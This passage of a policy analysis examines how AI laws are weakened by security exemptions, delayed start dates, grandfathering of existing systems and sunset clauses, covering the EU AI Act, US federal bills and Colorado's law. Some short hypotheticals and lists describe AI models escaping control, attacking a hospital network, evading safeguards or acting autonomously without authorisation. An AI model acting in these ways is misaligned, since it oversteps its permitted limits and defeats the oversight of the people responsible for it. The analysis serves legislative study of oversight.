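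Even a lawful facial recognition search scans everyone who passes the cameras. Suppose that 50,000 people pass through a station while the police look for one kidnapper, and the system wrongly matches one face in 10,000. It will produce about five false matches and at most one correct match. The Act forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect based only on such a match, though a police force might argue that a brief stop isn't such a decision.

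Police can get around the ban more easily by using recorded footage. They may search it in connection with any criminal offence, not just the 16 types. They can ask for authorisation up to 48 hours later, and need none to identify an initial suspect from verifiable facts about the offence. The definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays" so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few seconds, but it sets no maximum delay. In 2025 Hungary extended police use of facial recognition to petty offences and to identifying people who attend banned events such as Budapest Pride. Attending a banned march is not one of the 16 types of offence, so whether the law breaches Article 5 depends largely on whether the system works fast enough to count as real-time.

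Penalties can also be weaker for public bodies. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all. For Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, the maximum is €1.5 million. Statewatch's *Cop out* describes how far both have adopted AI tools, including facial recognition at Europol. Under the deterrence formula, even good audits do little to deter a police force that faces no fine. Courts could sanction the force by refusing to admit the resulting evidence, but that depends on national law.

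Article 2(3), which excludes national security uses from the Act, also weakens the ban on police use of live facial recognition. The Act does not require a domestic intelligence service that runs such a system exclusively for national security to get a judge's approval, register the system or have a national law that permits its use. If the service then tells the police where a terrorism suspect is, the police benefit from a search they did not run. The Act could have required the police to treat such a tip as their own use of the system.

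### Security clauses in the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for defence. A large developer that sells its model to the Pentagon would still have to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and report incidents. But the U.S. House text's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and most of the bill's duties depend on that definition. Safety plans would not have to address those risks, and the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order because of them.

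The exclusion is sensible for harm that officials intend. If the armed forces used a model to disable an enemy's power grid, damage of more than $1 billion might be the purpose of the operation, and no safety plan could sensibly forbid it. The exclusion is much less sensible for accidents. If a model escaped control and attacked a hospital network while an Air Force unit was lawfully using it, government lawyers could say that the risk came from a lawful activity, namely running the model. A critic could reply that the escape was not a government activity.

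The text supports either reading, and a developer with large military contracts could rely on the broader one to leave its military deployments out of its plan. The developer would also have to judge whether secret operations were lawful. Congress could avoid both problems by excluding only harm that federal officials lawfully intend.

Some duties would apply even under the broad reading. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents whether or not they involve a catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to report the Air Force escape within 72 hours. The Under Secretary would learn of the escape, but the Secretary might have no power to act on the report.

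The bill handles publication better. If confidentiality obligations apply to a deployment "for reasons of security or national security", the developer can defer publishing its transparency report until it releases the model without those obligations, but it must still send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment begins.

The clause has two weaknesses. First, nobody in government has to confirm the security reason, and "security" must mean something wider than "national security" or the drafters would not have listed both. A developer and a bank could apparently create the condition themselves by signing a confidentiality agreement about cyber defence. Second, the deferral has no end date, so a model that only confidential customers use would never get a public report. Requiring an official to confirm the reason once a year would address both weaknesses.

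Developers can also redact published documents for national security reasons, as long as they describe and justify the redaction, keep the missing text for five years and send the Under Secretary a full copy. For IVO reports, the bill allows redactions only to the extent "reasonably necessary", and the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can have an overbroad redaction reviewed within 30 days. Neither the necessity test nor the review applies to redactions in safety plans, transparency reports and ordinary audits. Adding both provisions to section 4 would place very little burden on developers.

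These provisions work only if the Under Secretary's office can receive classified information. The bill doesn't mention security clearances or secure facilities, and a company commits a crime if it sends classified information to someone without clearance. The office might therefore not receive the promised unredacted copy for the deployments that the security clauses cover. The rule that limits access to people with a "specific need to know" applies to incident and risk reports but not to the deferred transparency reports, which looks like an oversight.

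### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The closest precedent for a refusal clause comes from arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of poison gas. International inspectors routinely visit chemical plants and other declared sites. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which a member state that suspects another of cheating can have inspectors sent to any site at short notice.

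The accused state has no right to refuse an inspection, but it can protect its secrets by covering sensitive equipment, shutting down computers and negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter. If it does so, it must make a reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. The treaty's executive council can also stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote.

Congress needed to pass a law to apply the treaty in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the Judiciary Committee added provisions that let the President block challenge inspections and stopped inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for analysis. The treaty's supporters disliked both provisions but backed the bill, intending to revise it when the House and Senate met to agree on a final text. That meeting never took place, because Congress put the bill unamended into a huge spending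 act in October 1998.

The refusal clause, a single sentence in the U.S. Code, lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility after deciding that a visit "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". "May" is a low bar, and the clause requires no written reasons, notice to Congress or other way of resolving the suspicion. The same law keeps inspectors away from pricing, personnel and research data "unless required by the Convention", an exception that lets the treaty prevail in a conflict and that the refusal clause lacks.

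The less dramatic ban on exporting samples could matter just as much. Inspectors bring their own instruments and rarely need an outside laboratory, but when they do, the analysis may determine whether a country has cheated. American laboratories could test the samples, but a rival government would have little reason to believe a result that cleared the United States. The FRONTIER Act's limits on what auditors may copy create a similar problem of proof.

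Before the law passed, the arms-control analyst Amy Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that other countries would "surely" exploit the same loopholes. They would turn away inspections that the United States had requested or block analysis abroad, and she wrote that this would gut the treaty's verification system. She also pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the inspection rules. They had not asked for the extra protection that members of Congress were giving their secrets.

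The outcome only partly fits her forecast. Routine inspections went ahead, apparently without serious trouble, and the Arms Control Association counted 524 at industrial facilities by February 2004. But no country had requested a challenge inspection by then, and none had by 2020. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined the case for requesting one after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma had killed about 43 people and injured more than 500.

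No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had occasion to refuse one. Defenders of the clause could call it harmless for that reason, while critics could argue that it helped make challenge inspections unusable, because other states could answer an American request by pointing out that the United States reserved the right to refuse one itself. States may also have held back because an accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, and an inspection that finds nothing may clear a guilty state. The American clause was probably one of several reasons, but the record is not enough to establish how much it mattered.

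The clause became law because supporters accepted a bad provision, expecting a later stage of the process to remove it, and that stage never took place. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act who plan to fix its security clauses later, perhaps during negotiations with the Senate, are taking the same risk.

### The argument for exemptions

The case for exempting security work rests on several premises, and they don't all support the same clause.

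The most familiar argument for these exemptions is the need for secrecy. Inspectors and published reports could reveal what an army's AI can do, and an enemy could use that knowledge. This risk supports withholding information from the public more than it supports exempting anyone from a duty. Requiring a model to pass a safety test reveals nothing as long as the results stay secret.

European governments also rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24* cites it to justify the exemption. The article is a good reason to keep the Commission from supervising a spy agency, but a weaker reason to free a private supplier from the rules on its product. The Court also distinguished between state agencies and private companies in 2020. For defence, the recital adds that international law is a more suitable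 framework. International law requires many states to review new weapons before using them, but each state reviews its own and few publish the results.

The premise does not apply at the federal level, because the US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. State legislatures, by contrast, generally cannot regulate federal agencies, so a state gives up almost no authority by exempting the Pentagon's own use of AI.

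The case for exemption also rests on command responsibility. Officers answer for the use of force, and they cannot do so properly if a civilian regulator can switch off a model during an operation. This is a strong argument against emergency orders that apply during operations. It is a weak argument against testing before delivery, and may even support such testing, since a commander can hardly take responsibility for faults that nobody looked for. The US military already accepts independent testing of its other equipment. Since 1983 a separate Pentagon office has had to report to Congress on major weapons before full production. Internal checks of this kind can be fragile, however, and the Defense Secretary cut the office's staff by about half in 2025.

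The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) argues that civil rules can affect armed forces even when those forces are exempt. The rules may change which products companies offer, lead to court rulings that limit what agencies can do, or add cost and risk. This helps explain why governments seek exemptions for their suppliers as well as for themselves. But the military also buys commercial AI because companies have already tested it on civilian customers, and weaker civil rules would make those products less reliable for soldiers too.

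If a law exempts both the agency and its supplier, the only limits on military AI may be the supplier's terms of sale. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A company can drop such terms at any time, and its competitors may never have imposed them.

### Narrower designs

Inspectors with security clearances answer the secrecy argument most directly. The United States already uses them at nuclear weapons plants, where an independent safety board with cleared staff has overseen safety since 1988. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must explain any decision to reject them. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the clearances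 to replace government reviews. That is a fair objection to using IVOs for classified work today, but the government decides who gets a clearance. A bill could give the Under Secretary ten cleared posts and a deadline for filling them. It should also prevent the agencies under inspection from controlling those clearances, because they could remove a troublesome inspector by revoking that person's clearance.

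Under case-by-case certification, the general rule stays in force and a senior official must sign each exception, as in American hazardous waste law. The President can exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if the country's paramount interest requires it, and must report the exemptions to Congress. In the 1990s, former workers at the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, better known as Area 51, sued over the burning of toxic waste in open pits. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base, but in 1995 President Bill Clinton exempted it from disclosing classified results, and the workers never got the information they wanted. Even so, a president had to renew the exemption every year. Article 2(3) of the AI Act requires neither inspection by a regulator nor annual renewal.

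A parallel security regulator applies similar duties through an agency that already handles secrets. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act gives this role to the NSA. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists incidents that must be reported to the Department of Defense, including evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and automated research towards more powerful AI. The list is wider than the FRONTIER Act's, and the Secretary of Defense could add to it. UPI reports that Senator Schiff introduced a bill in June to limit the department's own use of AI in lethal strikes and surveillance. Such a law would make a defence exemption in a civil bill much easier to accept, because military AI would still be subject to other rules.

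A security agency's other goals may conflict with safety. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a threat to the public and a valuable tool for the NSA. The agency reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company in 2017. By then outsiders had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and within months criminals and foreign states had used it in attacks that shut down hospitals and shipping terminals. An NSA reviewer might likewise be tempted to keep quiet about what a model can do. Sharing the results with the Under Secretary would give someone without that motive a chance to object.

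Reports to legislators are the weakest of these designs when used alone, because a committee cannot fine anyone. They work better when they are required each time an official uses a power to refuse oversight. The Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation by the department's inspector general to protect national security, but the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must give reasons. The 1998 chemical weapons law would have been far less objectionable with the same requirement.

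The FRONTIER Act uses such reports for emergency orders, and the Secretary of Commerce can put secret material in a classified annex. But the annex would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, not to the intelligence or armed services committees, which have the most experience with classified programmes. Sending it to those committees as well, with a list of every deployment whose public report a developer has deferred, would let someone outside the executive branch notice if the security clauses were becoming a general exemption.

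## Delayed start dates, phase-in and exemptions for existing systems

A delayed start date temporarily exempts every company from a law, while a security exemption permanently excludes some organisations. Sponsors readily offer delays because the duties and fines in the text stay unchanged.

### Three dates and the gaps between them

A law exists from the day it enters into force, and the government can then appoint officials and write rules under it. Its duties bind companies from its application date, and officials can punish breaches from its enforcement date. In a simple statute, all three dates are the same. A phase-in gives different duties different application dates.

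A company cannot be penalized for breaching a duty before that duty applies. If enforcement powers start later than the duties, there is a further period in which the company has duties but nobody can fine it for breaching them. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has such a gap for general-purpose models. The duties on model developers applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider were due a year later.

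Suppose a developer released a model with systemic risk in October 2025 without the evaluation of its dangers that the Act requires. The developer broke the law that day, but the Commission could not demand the test results until August 2026. EU law also forbids imposing a penalty that did not apply at the time of the offence. If the model was still on sale in August 2026 without an evaluation, the Commission could treat the breach as continuing and fine the developer for the time since then. If the developer had already replaced the model, it would probably escape a fine. Developers often replace leading models after about a year, so a one-year gap can cover most of a model's commercial life.

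A legislature can write a law's start date into the text or make it depend on an event, such as the publication of a technical standard. A fixed date lets everyone plan but may arrive before they are ready. A conditional date avoids that problem but gives whoever controls the event control over when the law starts.

South Korea kept the start date of its AI Basic Act, 22 January 2026, but the responsible ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The highest fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so the grace period reduces deterrence little. Compared with a delayed start, it has the advantage that officials can already point out mistakes and see which companies ignore them. But because the ministry granted the grace period itself, it can also extend it without a vote in the legislature.

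### The EU timetable and the 2026 postponement

| What starts | Date under the 2024 Act | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged |
| Bans, including the one on live facial recognition by police | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaking the bans; duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
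| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

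The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months and those for products by 12. The two main reasons in its recitals are that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Both delays were real. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. Their governments then voted in the Council to postpone the duties, partly because of that second delay.

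Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and the duties for products after 12 months, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. If the confirmation never came, the duties would have applied on two backstop dates. The text that the European Union adopted keeps only the backstop dates.

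The fixed date could make the rules start later than a conditional start would have. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 October 2026, the hiring rules would have started in April 2027, eight months before the date that now applies. But a conditional start would have rewarded companies for slowing the standards down, and many of the experts who write the standards work for companies. The fixed date removes that incentive. It does not guarantee that the standards will exist by December 2027, and if they do not, legislators will hear the same argument for postponing the rules again.

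The timing of the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators failed to agree in April before reaching a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the final text appeared on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. A company that had prepared for August had paid for its compliance work more than a year early, while a competitor that had bet on a delay had saved the money. Both are likely to take this into account when they prepare for the 2027 deadline.

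Once lawmakers reopened the Act to change its dates, they changed other parts of it too. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI, and now have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding. Most rules for AI in machinery moved to a separate law on machines. But the amendments also strengthened some enforcement. They added the two bans in the table and gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers, including on-site inspections, over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission had also wanted to drop the duty to register systems that a provider has exempted from the high-risk category, but lawmakers kept it in a shorter form.

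### Systems that already exist

Grandfathering exempts whatever already exists when a rule starts. The EU's exemption for general-purpose models is temporary. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, so it had to comply for that model immediately, but it has until August 2027 for GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Few companies will still depend on a 2024 model by then, so the concession weakens enforcement only slightly. It matters more for models with published weights, which other people can keep using indefinitely. A developer might also argue that further training of an old base model doesn't produce a new model, and so claim the later deadline for something much more capable than the original.

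The exemption for high-risk systems is much broader. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the application date. Under the amendments, a company that lawfully sells one unit before that date can keep selling other units of the same type and model, with no extra duties, "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". The text calls this a grace period, but it has an end date only for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

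The Omnibus delayed the duties by 16 months, and because existing systems are exempt, it may have permanently removed them for systems launched during that period. Under the original timetable, a hiring tool launched in January 2027 would have had to meet the full rules. It now counts as an existing system, so its supplier can sell the same design to private employers indefinitely without meeting those rules.

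The best-known evidence on grandfathering comes from American power plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict federal emission limits for new plants and left existing ones to state rules, which were often looser. Legislators expected the old plants to wear out and close, but many ran for decades longer. The Government Accountability Office's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012) found that generating units that had started up by 1978 produced 45 per cent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide and 64 per cent of the nitrogen oxides. Per unit of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units.

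Those figures overstate the effect of the exemption, because the newer units burned more natural gas, which contains hardly any sulphur. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) tried to isolate the effect using data on electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. It found that stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but it found no statistically significant effect on emissions in that period. The exemption clearly slowed the replacement of old plants, but how much extra pollution it caused is less certain.

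An old plant lost its exemption if its owner modified it enough to raise emissions, and lawyers fought for decades over what counted as a modification. In 1999 the federal government began suing utilities that had rebuilt old plants piece by piece and called the work routine maintenance. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to settle the dispute in the industry's favour with a rule that exempted replacement parts costing up to 20 per cent of the unit's value. A federal court struck the rule down in 2006.

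The EU's phrase "significant changes in their designs" is open to the same dispute, and software changes far more often than a boiler does. The exemption also discourages suppliers from fixing old systems. A company that finds a bias in its old hiring tool might come under the whole Act if it redesigns the tool to fix the bias, but would stay exempt if it left the tool alone. A legislature could remove this incentive by letting suppliers make safety corrections without losing the exemption, or by setting a final deadline for every old system, as the EU did for those used by public authorities.

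The analogy with power plants is weaker for frontier models, because competition retires them much faster. The July FRONTIER Act also has little grandfathering. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer's safety plan must apply to each of its frontier models, including those it released before the law.

### Colorado's two postponements

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, SB 205, in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and to assess those systems regularly. The duties were to start on 1 February 2026, almost 21 months after Governor Jared Polis signed the bill.

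Political support for the law was weak from the start. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* reports that almost immediately after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised in a letter to revisit the law, citing concerns from the technology industry. Weiser's office would have enforced it. Business and consumer groups failed to agree on changes in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. With the start date approaching, the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026.

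Polis then set up a working group of technology companies, other businesses, unions and lawyers, and the group's framework became SB 189. The bill passed in under two weeks in May 2026, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Companies will mainly have to tell people when AI plays a part in such a decision and give them a chance to appeal. They will not have to give the explanation SB 205 would have required of how the system contributes to decisions. The new duties start in January 2027, so no company ever had to comply with SB 205.

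Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won". A coalition of unions and consumer groups called SB 189 a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people.

The order of events suggests that the delay did not destroy the law. The governor, the sponsor and the enforcer had all promised changes well before the first postponement. The lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department would also have put pressure on the state even if the old law's duties had already started. A long wait does not always weaken a law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation became law in May 2016 and applied two years later with its duties intact, despite heavy lobbying over the original text. Changing it would have required a new proposal from the Commission and the agreement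 of both the Parliament and the Council.

The delay probably made the law easier to weaken. Once a law applies, companies have paid for compliance and have less to gain from repeal. Some people will have used it to challenge a decision, and they can tell legislators what they would lose. SB 205 never gained supporters of this kind. As each start date approached, those who preferred the original law also had a reason to accept a weaker one, because the alternative might have been another postponement. Most plausibly, Colorado's leaders wanted a lighter law and the delay gave them two years to write one. A long phase-in is therefore most dangerous to a law when the officials who signed it already have doubts.

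In other states, lighter duties tend to take effect sooner. *United States*, Tam's survey of frontier AI rules, gives January 2026 as the start date for California's disclosure law, about three months after its signing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, about a year after its signing. Illinois's annual audits, the most demanding requirement in the three laws, begin in 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act's clock

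The July FRONTIER Act has both fixed and conditional start dates. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that it became law on 1 January 2027.

| Date | What starts | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports on newly released models; emergency orders | Nothing in the text |
| 30 June 2027 | Rules for safety plans and for licensing assessors; the channel for incident reports | A late Under Secretary |
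| 1 January 2028 | Safety plans, audits and registration for large developers | Nothing in the text |
| One year after the first suitable licence | Assessments of very large developers | A late licence, or none |

Some of these duties could take practical effect later than their dates suggest. Developers must send incident reports through a channel that the Under Secretary has 180 days to create. If the channel opens three months late, the 72-hour reporting duty has no practical effect for those three months. A large developer must "retain" an auditor by 1 January 2028, but the bill sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The safety plan is due on the same day, so an auditor hired then would have no record of compliance to check and might not report until the end of 2028.

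Agencies often miss deadlines of this kind. Two years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in response to the financial crisis, the law firm Davis Polk found that agencies had missed more than 60 per cent of the Act's rulemaking deadlines that were already due. A court can order a late agency to act, but the lawsuit also takes time. The Under Secretary's unfunded office would also normally have to take public comments on each rule.

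The assessments by IVOs, the licensed private assessors, come last. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". In months after enactment,

latest hiring date = L + 12

where L is the month of the first suitable licence. If the rules arrive on time in June 2027 and the first licence follows six months later, L is 12. The developers then have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, which must report at least every six months. The first assessment could arrive as late as July 2029, two and a half years after the bill became law.

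The duty begins at the later of two dates. One depends on the Under Secretary granting a licence, and the other is 90 days after a developer becomes very large. If the Under Secretary never grants a licence, the duty never starts, because section 5(b) contains no backstop date.

An Under Secretary who disliked the system could bring this about by doing nothing, but a conscientious one might also bring it about. To license an applicant, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable protection against catastrophe. Few people have both the skills for this work and no ties to an AI company, and an honest expert may doubt that any present method can ensure that protection.

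One added sentence would fix the problem if it required assessments from 1 July 2028 at the latest and had the Under Secretary's office carry them out if no IVO has a licence. Without it, Congress would learn from the Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the IVO market that nobody had a licence, but would have to pass another law to start the duty.

The ban on overlapping state rules needs to start when the federal duties that replace them do. A federal statute takes effect on the day it becomes law unless its text specifies otherwise. If the preemption clause took effect that day, California would lose the power to enforce its rules on safety plans in January 2027, a year before the federal duty to have a plan began. During that year, large developers would have no enforceable duty to publish a plan. Illinois's audits would never begin. Congress could avoid such a gap by overriding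 state rules on each subject only when the federal duty on that subject applies to the developer concerned.

### Eighteen months and the pace of new models

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, or on 1 July 2028 if it were enacted on 1 January 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, though they note that the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

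Models change much faster than these provisions take effect. Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Mythos model in April 2026, according to CSIS. By mid-June it had Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government then forced it to withdraw. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following June. If a leading developer releases a significant new version every three months, it will release four before the FRONTIER Act's safety plans are due, six before most of the SAFE AI Act applies, and possibly ten before the first IVO report.

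Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams. He also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The SAFE AI Act's starting period is six to nine times as long as the wait he proposed, so developers could put several models through that cycle before an evaluator arrived.

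Counting versions exaggerates the loss, because many are small improvements and some raise the danger more than others. But nobody knows in advance which version will raise it most. Both bills address this in part by letting the Secretary issue emergency orders early. In 2027 and 2028, however, the Secretary would have that power without the resident evaluators or IVOs meant to detect the danger.

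### Why some delay is reasonable

The EU requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but until a standard explains how to measure it, engineers may not know how to comply. Two careful companies may run different tests and both turn out to be wrong. Small companies suffer most because they cannot afford to do the work twice. Fair notice also matters legally, since a court will hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule whose meaning the regulator had not yet settled.

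Starting on time without enough assessors can do harm too. The EU's stricter law on medical devices applied from May 2021 and required manufacturers to get new certificates from approved private bodies. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications and the bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Hospitals risked losing devices that worked well, and in 2023 the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. It was reasonable for the FRONTIER Act to wait for an IVO "with capacity", but the Act should also have set a final date.

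These arguments justify different delays for different duties. A new testing method may take two years to develop, but a company can report an incident by email the day after enactment. Large developers covered by California's law have had to publish safety plans since January 2026, so a year is a long time for them to write one for Washington. Even an audit requirement may not need a year's delay, since the White House already expects frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

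### Ways to make the wait less costly

A bill could require incident reports and the preservation of test logs from the first day, because these duties need no preparation. Officials could not punish a company for skipping a test before the testing duty applied, but they would learn how companies behave while the rules were being written. If a log showed a serious danger, the Secretary could use an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act already requires transparency reports immediately, though these may contain little information in the first year, because they describe assessments under a safety plan that developers are not yet required to have.

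Congress could require each developer to comply with the safety plan it has already published until the federal rules take effect. A developer could hardly claim that it had no notice of the requirements, since it wrote the plan. It might try to weaken the plan just before the law took effect, so the bill should hold it to the version in force when the bill was introduced, unless the Under Secretary approves a change.

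An agency can also save months of procedure by issuing an interim rule first and taking comments afterwards, but this does nothing about a shortage of inspectors. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write interim security rules for dangerous chemical plants, and the department published them the following April. It was slower to add staff, and in 2013 the Government Accountability Office estimated that the department might need another seven to nine years to review the security plans that plants had submitted.

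CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The SAFE AI Act could therefore make those evaluations compulsory on enactment and leave the binding safety standards, which the government still has to write, until month 18.

Congress has sometimes made a strict rule take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages up to May 1990. Any waste without a standard by then would be banned from landfills. Waste companies therefore wanted the agency to finish, and it largely kept to the timetable. Deemed approval has the opposite effect, because a company gains when the regulator is late. The FRONTIER Act could set a strict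 default by giving a government evaluator full access to any very large developer that has no licensed IVO by July 2028. Developers who preferred a private assessor would then have a reason to help one qualify.

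## Automatic expiry

A sunset clause ends a law, or a power that the law creates, on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Like a late start date, expiry shortens the time a law is in force. Sponsors offer a sunset clause to opponents who might tolerate a rule for a few years but not permanently.

Review clauses, expiring budgets and expiring licences resemble sunset clauses but work differently. A review clause makes officials re-examine a law but leaves it in force. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If legislators ignore the report, the Act stays as it is.

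An authorisation of funds can also expire. In the United States this rarely ends a programme, because Congress often keeps funding it. The Congressional Budget Office found that Congress provided more than $500 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorisations had expired. If the money does stop, companies still have their legal duties, but the regulator has no staff to check that they comply.

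A deadlock in the legislature frees companies from the duties in an expiring statute, because those duties end when the statute lapses. But if a company needs the legislature to renew its licence, the same deadlock forces it to stop operating when the licence lapses.

### Charters that expire

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed AI charters would be licences that expire. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would need reapproval every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would have to get their charters from Congress. Congress could then question a company without first suspecting it of wrongdoing, and the company would have a strong motive to keep good records.

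But anyone able to block a bill would also have power over the company. In 1811 the 20-year charter of the first Bank of the United States came up for renewal. The Senate split evenly, the Vice President voted no, and the bank closed. Jayapal models her system on the national banks, which also started with 20-year charters, in the 1860s. Congress extended those charters several times and made them perpetual in 1927.

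The threat of closure may also weaken as a company grows. By year ten its models might run in hospitals, banks and government offices, and few legislators would vote to switch them off because the company had skipped a test. The threat would be more credible against a small company, whose models are usually less dangerous.

Under American administrative law, a company that applies for renewal in time keeps its licence for a continuing activity until the agency decides. The Indian Point 2 reactor near New York City ran for about five years under this rule after its licence expired in 2013. The rule would protect smaller AI companies, whose charters would come from a new federal authority, but it doesn't apply to Congress. Unless the bill added a similar rule, a billion-dollar company could apply two years early and still lose its charter because the Senate ran out of time.

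### What would lapse under the June draft

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) sets several provisions to expire three years after enactment, including the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, the audits, the freeze on state laws, and the legal basis of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce could keep the centre open as an ordinary office, as it does now, but the centre would have no power over developers.

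The whistleblower protection has no end date. It covers reports of violations of federal law and also the kinds of disclosure listed in a statute for federal employees, including warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, though Bullock read it as covering only the violations. Once the duties had lapsed, skipping a promised test would seldom violate federal law, so an employee who reported it would probably be protected only if they reasonably believed it created such a danger to the public.

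Breaches committed before the law expired would stay punishable, because under a general federal statute the end of a temporary law doesn't cancel penalties already incurred. The government normally has five years to sue. The draft requires developers to keep audit reports and supporting material for five years, but the section containing that requirement expires after three. A developer that did not yet expect a lawsuit could apparently delete its files the day after expiry, while the government still had years to sue.

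The auditors' immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes is in the same section. Suppose an auditor approves a model in month 34 and the model causes a disaster in month 40. The general statute preserves liabilities but doesn't mention immunities, so the auditor couldn't be sure it was still protected. A cautious auditor might stop taking clients in the final year.

States could regulate the development of models again once the freeze ended. Courts generally treat a displaced state law as dormant, so California could resume enforcing SB 53 without a new vote, unless it had repealed the law or disbanded its enforcement staff in the meantime. It is less clear whether a state could pass a law in 2029 that takes effect in 2030, because the draft forbids states to "establish" such laws during the freeze.

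### Who gains if Congress does nothing

The effect of a deadlock depends on which half of the bargain expires.

| Federal duties | Preemption of state law | Result if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expire | Expires | States regulate alone (June draft) |
| Expire | Permanent | Nobody regulates the displaced subjects |
| Permanent | Expires | Federal duties apply, and states can add stricter ones |
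| Permanent | Permanent | Federal duties alone apply to the displaced subjects (July FRONTIER Act) |

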